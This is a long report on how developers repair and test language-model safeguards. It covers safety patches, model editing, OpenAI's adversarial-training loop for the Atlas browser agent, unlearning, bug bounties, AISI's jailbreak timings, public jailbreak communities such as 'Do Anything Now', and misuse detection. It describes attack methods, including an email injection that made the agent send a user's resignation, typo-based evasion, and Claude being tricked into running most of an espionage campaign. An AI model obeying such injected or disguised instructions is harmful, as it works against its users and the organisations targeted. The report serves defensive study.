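A patch adds a small trained component to a model whose original weights stay frozen. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 artificial tokens in front of every request. These work like an invisible system prompt, except that training sets their numerical values directly and they don't correspond to any words. The researchers first train the tokens to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to make those answers more likely relative to the original model's unsafe ones.

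For Llama 2, an old Meta model, the patch added 0.003% more parameters and took 1.7 hours to train. It reduced toxic language by 69%, compared with 73% for LoRA, a common method that trains a larger set of added parameters inside the model. In tests with harmful requests, patched models resisted attacks about as well as the safer model they had imitated. The method requires a safer model to imitate, and the developer may not have one if a new exploit affects all its models.

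Combining several patches is not as easy as removing one. The researchers made one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias, then tried to use them together. The toxicity patch alone had cut the toxic rate from 100% to 43%.

| Way of combining the patches | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| Average the two | 100% |
| Train the second on top of the first | 83% |
| Keep training the same patch, with some old examples mixed in | 58% |

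The paper calls its patches "composable", but these figures hardly support that. A developer that releases a patch for every exploit would have to retest all earlier fixes each time.

Model editing changes a few of the weights by calculation instead of ordinary training. Some layers of a language model behave like a lookup table, in which the internal vector for a word (the key) retrieves another vector (the value) that influences what the model writes next. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) edits this table so that the keys for dangerous words retrieve values that lead to a refusal.

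They start with 200 harmful requests and have GPT-4 pick out the dangerous word or phrase in each. They compute a key by averaging over several sentences that contain the word. Next, they search for a value that makes the model refuse the harmful request but leaves its answer to a neutral question about the same word as it was. Finally, they compute the new weights:

W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

W is the old weight matrix and K holds the keys. R is the difference between the target values and the values W produces. C summarises the keys in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change small where it would disturb normal writing.

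On Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model, the edit cut average attack success from 82.1% to 6.7%, compared with 23.2% after safety training with LoRA. Conversation quality changed little, scoring 6.77 before the edit and 6.84 after. On the better protected Llama 2, attack success fell from 23.2% to 0.1%, but the conversation score dropped from 6.89 to 6.31. Editing for one kind of harm often helped with others, apparently because the model represents dangerous words from different fields in similar ways.

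Four successive edits didn't weaken one another, unlike the two patches that Arif and colleagues combined. A likely reason is that all four edits taught the model the same standard refusal, whereas the patches had different aims. The method's dependence on particular words is a more serious worry. Wang and colleagues didn't test requests in code, where the dangerous word never appears.

Patches and edits appeal to developers of open-weight models because they can send users a small file instead of a whole new model. However, *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that a weight change can reveal what the developer edited. Publishing a fix may therefore help attackers exploit copies that users haven't updated, as it does with ordinary software.

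### Retraining on attacks: the Atlas loop

The best public account of a company repeatedly using adversarial training on a live product is about Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Atlas has an AI agent that can read pages and act for the user.

Users were posting successful prompt injections against Atlas soon after its launch in October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) set out a loop for finding new attacks and training against them:

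1. A language model trained to attack proposes a hostile instruction to hide in a page or an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns everything the agent thought and did.
3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. It learns from its successes and failures through reinforcement learning.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that still beat the current one.
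5. Staff use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards outside the model.
6. The new version goes out to users, and the attacker starts on it.

In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent against this and similar attacks, and released the retrained version to all Atlas users.

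OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed. Staff can also feed real-world attacks into the same loop, so they can use it to respond to incidents as well as to prevent them.

OpenAI gave no success rates before and after training, and didn't say how long one round takes. GPT-6 Astra's better results against indirect prompt injection are consistent with a loop that works, but those tests compare whole models, so they can't isolate the loop's effect. OpenAI expects nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Experts interviewed in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) went further and called the risks "a feature not a bug".

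### Whether the list of attacks ever ends

Critics object that training on known attacks never ends, because attackers can always invent another disguise, and that each round takes time and money. Chen and colleagues add that repeated fine-tuning can make a model forget other things it has learned. This criticism applies much better to adversarial training than to the Rapid Response method they aim it at, because Peng and colleagues' best defence retrained a separate classifier, which can't damage the main model's abilities.

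There is good evidence that new disguises keep becoming available. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes a threshold that researchers have seen repeatedly. A model that can't decode a disguised request answers harmlessly, but once a more capable model can decode it, the attack works unless safety training has covered that form of disguise. In the benchmark, encoding tricks produced unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time, compared with about 36% for role-play. The rate for encoding tricks may be low partly because the tested models couldn't decode some of the requests, a limitation the next model won't have.

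But a round of training usually protects a model against many more attacks than the ones it includes. Even if all of Astra's failures on OpenAI's biology attack prompts were in the half written by an unfamiliar attacking system, Astra still refused about 95% of that half. An attacker who studied Astra itself would probably succeed more often.

To avoid having to collect a list of prompts, researchers using latent adversarial training disturb the model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, and train the model to behave well anyway. In Assogba and colleagues' comparison, this reached higher peak safety than their steering method on three of the four models. On the fourth, it was about equally safe but reduced usefulness more. Staff can't adjust its effect after training, whereas they can turn steering up or down.

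Training and steering may work in similar ways. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) extracted a direction from a model's activations before and after safety training. In two Qwen models, adding this direction to the model before safety training produced refusals, and subtracting it after training undid the defence. Results on other models were weaker. Where this holds, steering could quickly preview the effects of training, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model might also be able to remove the protection without retraining.

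The objection is right that training will never stop every attack, but each entry on the list covers a family of attacks and makes the next one harder to find. Who writes the list matters a great deal, because a fixed collection of old prompts becomes outdated. An attacker that starts again on every new version of the model, as in the Atlas loop, at least keeps looking for the current model's weaknesses.

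### Unlearning

A model that has learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and a new jailbreak can extract it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak gets a poor answer. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model to do badly on selected dangerous material while keeping its performance on everything else.

If this worked perfectly, disguising a request would no longer help. It suits facts that few people need, such as the details of a particular weapon. It suits hacking much less well, because finding a flaw takes the same general skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Choosing what to remove, retraining and retesting would also take too long for an emergency.

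A related technique, circuit breakers, suggests possible side effects. It retrains the model so that its internal representation of harmful content no longer resembles the original, which stops the model from completing a harmful answer. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, the technique raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen resisted from 20.6% to 86.6%, but Qwen's score on school maths fell from 96% to 17%. The maths score of Google's Gemma 2 fell only from 79% to 73%.

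Assogba and colleagues also found that circuit breakers reduced fluency to almost nothing on three of four models. This result is weaker evidence of harm because they measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where garbled text may mean the technique is working as intended.

### The options compared

Two further options don't repair the model. The first is feature removal, which means switching off part of the product, such as file uploads or web browsing. This completely stops exploits that depend on that part but has no effect on others.

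The second is to roll back to an earlier version of the model. Rollback works best when a recent change introduced the weakness. An older model may also be less capable, so an attacker gains less by jailbreaking it. But rollback also brings back old weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, refused far fewer of OpenAI's biology attack prompts than Astra did.

In the table, M marks entries based mainly on measurements, and J marks judgements based on how the fix works. Most measurements come from small models, and few experiments tested a fix against attackers who had time to adapt to it.

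| Fix | Time to deploy | Coverage of variants | Cost to harmless use | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt instruction | Minutes to write, hours to test (J) | Poor and uneven (M) | More refusals, little loss of ability (M) | Very easy (J) |
| Matching examples in the prompt | Hours (J) | Good on the known attack (M), uncertain on variants (J) | Slower answers, little loss of ability (M) | Very easy (J) |
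| Text pattern | Hours (J) | Poor (M) | Some extra refusals (M) | Very easy (J) |
| Lower classifier threshold | Minutes to hours (J) | Only what the classifier half recognises (J) | Can be high (J) | Very easy (J) |
| Retrained classifier | A few hours to train and evaluate, days to release (M) | Good (M) | Usually small, larger in related subjects (M) | Easy if the old version is kept (J) |
| Steering on every request | Hours to days (J) | Often good (M) | From modest to severe (M) | Very easy (J) |
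| Conditional steering | Days (J) | Good, if the condition recognises the attack (M) | Usually small, occasionally disastrous (M) | Very easy (J) |
| Small trained patch | About two hours to train (M), days to test (J) | About as good as the model it imitates (M) | Small alone, but patches interfere (M) | Easy for one, harder for several (J) |
| Model edit | Hours to days (J) | Good on ordinary wording (M), doubtful on coded requests (J) | Small to moderate (M) | Easy if the old weights are kept (J) |
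| Adversarial training | Weeks or longer (J) | Good on related attacks, weaker on new forms (M) | Moderate in small models (M) | Hard without losing later improvements (J) |
| Unlearning | Weeks or longer (J) | Potentially very good (J) | High where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap (J) | Hard without losing later improvements (J) |
| Feature removal | Minutes to hours (J) | Complete or none (J) | Everyone loses the feature (J) | Very easy (J) |
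| Rollback | Hours, if the old version is still available (J) | Uncertain (J) | Loss of newer abilities (J) | Easy (J) |

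## Paid attack trials: red teams and bug bounties

Most of the laboratory experiments tested fixes against existing attacks. To find out what happens once attackers adapt, a developer can pay people to attack the repaired system. It can hire or invite a group, called a red team, or run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the exploits they report.

Attacks adapted to a defence do far better than old ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, describes an automated attack that beat even the strongest deployed classifiers. A low success rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of how long a fix will last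 once attackers start working on it.

### Anthropic's first trial

Anthropic recruited people through HackerOne to attack its first constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including university professors, experienced testers and newcomers. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

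The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the technique got answered. An answer passed if an automated grader found that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told the participants how the defence was built. For most of the trial, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would not have this help to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

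None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best report passed five questions, and the best participant passed six across all of their reports. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest, so a different set of questions could have made the results look much better or worse.

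The researchers estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the trial, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid them $95,000, or about $20 per hour. Someone with a valuable private technique may have decided that the pay was too low to justify revealing it.

Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting weaknesses in the grader rather than in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless. Others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. A benchmark with fixed prompts would not have exposed this grading problem, because nobody would have been looking for an easier way to win.

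One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The staff found a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this. Staff should therefore check during triage whether the classifier missed the harmful text, or flagged it and the system failed to stop the output.

To compare this system with the improved classifiers that followed, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the trial's queries. The model's own training let through 14% of the attacks, the trial's classifiers 0.5%, and the new classifiers fewer still. But the participants had written these attacks against the old system. In a public demonstration in 2025, attackers found one universal jailbreak after about 3,700 hours of combined effort.

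### Attack, repair and attack again

The fullest public record of retesting comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who put four successive classifier systems through similar trials. They used eight questions and classed a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Techniques that passed on all eight |
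|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Anthropic built the exchange classifier in response to attacks on the first system, and the second row shows the results when testers attacked it directly. They found vulnerabilities about half as often as in the first system. The four techniques that fully defeated the first system took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own reports, and the one that defeated the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

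Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. That is the lowest rate of the four, but it rests on one event. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Techniques that passed on all eight questions were rarer. The last trial would have produced 1.1 of them on average at the first system's rate, and none about 32% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person may send thousands while refining a single idea.

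The trials also became easier for the attackers. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and removed the credit limit on their queries. It also replaced four of the eight questions. Better-equipped attackers should have found more, so the improvement may be larger than the table shows. Overall, the results are good evidence that the cheaper final system is no weaker than the expensive ones before it, and moderate evidence that it is stronger.

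### How long AISI needs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of most leading developers, and it often reports how long its experts needed to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies compares two models released six months apart. Breaking the first took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking the second took more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same comparison as a 40-fold difference in effort for certain kinds of malicious request.

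| Model | Time AISI needed |
|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models | About 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours for single exchanges, days for long agentic tasks |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Often hours, in every round of testing |

The table doesn't show a steady trend because breaking times depend heavily on the kind of request. Davies cites a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that has protected a model well against biological misuse therefore can't assume that its other safeguards are equally strong. The latest models from different companies took from about half an hour to five hours to break, and AISI had broken every model it tried. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' spending on particular safeguards, because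 more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition that AISI ran with the testing firm Gray Swan.

These times are short compared with repair times. Anthropic's 2025 plan allowed one to ten days for many classifier adjustments, so a team as skilled as AISI's could find the next jailbreak before the developer releases a fix for the last one. Few attackers are that skilled, but against those who are, a developer needs measures that don't depend on knowing the exact technique, such as suspending accounts or temporarily blocking a wider category of requests.

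### What developers changed, and who checked

AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic conversations. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every confirmed high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak from its other outside testers. Those jailbreaks came from a separate exercise, so this result doesn't show whether the safeguards stop the one AISI found.

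For the next model, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the defences over several rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

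Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that judges suspicious conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. The times AISI took are therefore not estimates of how long a criminal would need. But the access makes the testing more useful for repairs, because a tester who can see why an attack failed can search for weak spots systematically. Four private testing organisations got similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

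OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. It measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps each:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
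| With the jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

This tests a fix better than checking whether a single forbidden answer gets through. The second row shows that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the later drop came from the safeguards. The 0% applies only to this jailbreak, and despite all that computing, AISI's experts still found others by their own methods.

Part of OpenAI's response came in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also reran its older jailbreaks on Astra to check that earlier fixes still worked.

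Testing doesn't have to wait for a launch. OpenAI describes AISI's work on its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as a continuing collaboration. After an incident, a developer with such an arrangement can call on a team that already knows the system. That team can start on an emergency fix within hours because access and confidentiality terms are already settled.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" shows

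Developers often summarise a trial by saying that nobody found a universal jailbreak. CNAS treated the January 2026 trial as the first time Anthropic's approach had produced this result, although two of the company's earlier trials had ended the same way. Such a result is more or less reassuring depending on how the trial defined a universal jailbreak, how much effort went into finding one, and who the attackers were.

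Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, but their headline result counts only techniques that passed on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system passed on at least six, so it arguably meets the paper's own definition and could give an attacker most of what they need.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours also doesn't show that the rate is zero. By the rule used earlier for failed attempts, it excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one per 580 hours. If 600 people each spend an hour trying to break a popular new model on its first day, they will together spend more than 580 hours. Most of them will be less skilled than the paid testers, but they can share what they learn.

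The attackers' skill probably matters more than the hours they spend, so an expert's hours and a newcomer's can't simply be added together. In the trial of the two-stage cascade, participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. Fable 5 had a bounty of over 1,000 hours before its release, but AISI then developed a jailbreak for single exchanges in only hours.

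Even so, making jailbreaks partial and laborious protects people when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who had about a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to any one question. If a project had ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In practice, the steps aren't independent, and attackers can retry or look up a missing step elsewhere. The calculation also wouldn't apply to someone with a universal jailbreak.

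A careful summary of a trial would therefore include who attacked the system, for how long, with what information and for what reward, and how far the best attempt got. The last detail is the most useful for incident response, because staff who know that an attack passed on six questions out of eight can tell where to expect the next one. If the summary reports only "none found", they have nothing to prepare for.

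### Bounties as a way to receive reports

A trial ends on a set date, but people keep finding jailbreaks afterward. A standing bounty gives them somewhere to report what they find, and the developer's rules determine which findings get reported.

Anthropic (2025) limited its May 2025 bounty to universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It paid up to $25,000 for each confirmed universal jailbreak of an unreleased classifier system. Anthropic admitted participants by invitation so that staff could answer reports promptly. When that bounty closed, it moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or forums. This is useful because the person who first notices a public jailbreak often didn't invent it.

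In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in that model. It asked security researchers for potential jailbreaks, universal or not, and didn't mention payment in the announcement. Techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt don't count, since Anthropic publishes those prompts.

OpenAI divides reports by type. Its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, while the GPT-5.5 system card lists a separate bug bounty for biology. The bounty rules that Google and Microsoft published in 2025 were narrower. Google's bounty for AI products did not pay for jailbreaks, and Microsoft's bounty for Copilot excluded prompt attacks that affect only the person who writes them. Both companies do pay for prompt injection that exposes another user's data.

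Someone who finds a jailbreak for a kind of harm that no bounty covers has little reason to report it and may not know where to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, even though the companies can usually implement a fix once they know. Several official channels exist, but each accepts only certain findings about certain models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which has tested safeguards for Anthropic, so he knows the problem well but works in a business that better reporting would help.

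The best payment rule for a trial may not be the best for receiving reports. In its later trials, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, so that testers would keep working toward the most dangerous result. But a developer responding to incidents also wants to hear about partial jailbreaks early, because an attacker may extend them within days, as AISI did with Fable 5. A small, quick payment for a reproducible partial jailbreak, with more if someone later extends it, would give the developer time to prepare.

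Confidentiality also affects how urgent a report is, since a secret technique scores lower than a public one on Anthropic's severity scale. Paying someone to stay silent until there is a fix therefore lowers the immediate risk as well as saving the company embarrassment, but only until someone else finds the same technique. If the rules forbid the reporter from telling other developers, the company that received the report has to warn them itself.

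### Advice from the NCSC and AISI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, worked with the AI Security Institute (AISI) on how to run such programmes. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how well the methods for disclosing software vulnerabilities suit AI safeguards. It covers paid bounties and disclosure programmes, which don't have to pay. Professional Security reports that the advice draws on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan attack competition and testing leading models.

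Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises three main principles. The developer should define the scope clearly, so participants know what counts as success. It should finish its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

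In Anthropic's first trial, participants found ways to satisfy the grading criteria without obtaining much that was dangerous, which shows why the scope needs so much care. Anthropic later gave testers sample questions and the criteria, which improved the quality of the reports. The developer's own review also matters, because if staff already know of an easy jailbreak and haven't fixed it, dozens of people may report it and the company will pay for information it already had.

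The third principle helps with disputes as well as repairs. When a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic examined the published examples. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Outsiders had to take the company's word for this. With an identifier for the original conversation, an independent reviewer could have checked which model produced each answer and whether a fallback model had stepped in.

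The NCSC and AISI expected such programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to encourage responsible reporting. But they warned that a programme doesn't make a model safer by itself and that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work. A developer without good basic security practices may not handle the reports properly. They left several questions open, including what rewards participants need, how public a programme should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where a customer has deployed the model.

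The workload can grow quickly. Suppose a new model attracts 200 reports in its first week, and each takes two hours to reproduce and assess. That is 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people, before any repairs begin. With only three people, a critical jailbreak reported on Monday could wait more than two weeks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, therefore urges programmes to decide before reports arrive whether universal jailbreaks are in scope, who will triage them, and how long reporters should wait before publishing. A developer with a small team could begin by invitation, as Anthropic did, and admit more people as it learns how many reports it can answer. It would still need a separate address, monitored day and night, for reports of dangerous jailbreaks already in use.

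## Records of live systems: how exploits are noticed, spread and persist

Unlike paid testers, people who trade jailbreaks on a forum or use one to break into a company usually don't report what they find, so the developer has to discover the exploit on its own. Most of what outsiders know about these exploits comes from publicly posted prompts and developers' accounts of misuse they caught.

### Jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023

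In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreaks in public circulation. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat service Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost every time.

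Most contributors seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families were small, each shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The durations measure how long people kept posting versions of a jailbreak, not how long it worked, since people may go on sharing a prompt for months after a fix.

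New jailbreak families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. A developer that watches only public websites may therefore learn of a jailbreak weeks or months late. *PrompTrend* (2025), a later monitoring project, also recorded 42.9% of its jailbreaks first on Discord. Attacks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time and those from Reddit 2.1%, so staff who monitor these communities have to test many useless prompts to find a dangerous one.

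### How well old jailbreaks work on newer models

Shen and colleagues also tried 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions that the model was not allowed to answer under OpenAI's rules, and asked each question five times with each jailbreak.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Best single jailbreak |
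|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions included subjects such as political lobbying and financial advice, which the model often discussed anyway. By November, adding a jailbreak made an answer less likely. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside an old jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks. They easily got around it by putting typing errors in 10% of the words, which raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

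The earliest of these families, "Do Anything Now", appeared in the collection in January 2023, ten months before the November version. OpenAI may have responded sooner than that, since the fix could have come at any time after the June version and the company may have protected the ChatGPT website earlier by other means. Timing a fix properly would require retesting the same jailbreak every day or week.

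Later tests also found that the best-known jailbreak wording had become less effective, while other prompts based on the same idea still worked. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, in *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, tested 17 commercial chat products by hand in late 2024. "Do Anything Now" succeeded only 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, depending on the testers' goal. Other role-play prompts succeeded 48.5% to 69.9% of the time, and prompts that hid the request in a story succeeded slightly more often.

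Fixes also reach products unevenly. In the same test, one product still leaked training data in response to an exploit that Dropbox had described publicly eight months earlier. Unit 42 didn't name the products, so customers couldn't tell whether theirs was the one that leaked data.

The gap between developers was still wide a year later. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, used well-documented jailbreaks and found that every Anthropic model it tested resisted more than 75% of them. Google's models, apart from Gemini 3.0 Pro, resisted fewer than half, and some as few as 27%.

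Old techniques can become dangerous again when combined. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for combinations of simple public techniques that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field. In the two vulnerable models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, searches guided by experts found roughly ten times as many such combinations as random searches. Neither kind of search found any for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A developer that reruns its old jailbreaks after each update should therefore test them in combination as well as one at a time.

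None of these studies measures how long developers take to fix a jailbreak after learning of it. Researchers have retested individual jailbreaks, including one called "Inception", which the next section covers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers' response times remain opaque. They want an independent body to publish fix times for each model.

### How developers notice misuse

A classifier alert can be worth investigating even when the classifier has blocked the request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), staff investigated partly because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic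 does not offer service.

A new exploit may not trigger an alert, since classifiers learn mostly from older attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly detection worsens, using timestamped jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, cut misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

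That works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector misses a completely new kind, it labels those attacks harmless and learns the wrong lesson. For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks for the effect of a jailbreak:

1. Separate the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries.
2. Attach it to several other questions that are known to be harmful.
3. Run these through the model and check whether it gives harmful answers.

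This caught some new attacks that the first detector missed. But it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall and had a false positive rate of 1%, so it is better for alerting staff than for blocking requests automatically. Both results may be optimistic. The researchers had no access to developers' real traffic, so they estimated the popularity of many jailbreaks from votes on a website, and they assumed attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

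Staff can detect some misuse only by comparing conversations. Anthropic describes a Chinese app company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Clustering, or grouping conversations with similar content or instructions, can reveal such an operation. In some political influence campaigns, users gave Claude almost identical instruction files in hundreds of sessions.

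Investigators also look for links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses or payment methods. Anthropic traced one account to proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Accounts linked this way may have only a reseller in common, so staff need more evidence before treating them as one group.

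Outsiders can have information that the developer lacks. A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation that worked through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic had records of someone writing the station's scripts, and the researchers knew who was behind the station.

Most of these methods require records to search. The platform for life scientists sent some of its requests through a service that stored no conversations. A developer that offers this privacy has to rely more on account information and on alerts at the time of the request.

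### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a developer catching an attack in progress. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

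The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Not published | The group starts using Claude for the campaign |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the sustained activity |
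| The next ten days | Staff map the campaign, ban accounts as they find them, notify affected organisations and work with authorities |
| After the discovery | Anthropic improves its cybersecurity classifiers and begins building prototypes for earlier detection |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic risked warning the group before the investigation was complete by banning accounts one by one, but waiting would probably have been worse. In one of the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw. In another, it took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent at most 20 minutes reviewing the results. Even at six hours each, Claude could have copied and sorted 40 databases one after another through an account left open for ten days.

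The investigation lasted ten days, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out the time to detection without a start date. Anthropic says only that the false story let the group avoid notice "for long enough to launch their campaign". It doesn't say how many accounts it banned, how soon each victim was told, or whether the group came back. A developer planning its own response would learn more from the time to detection and these other missing facts than from the detailed description of the attack.

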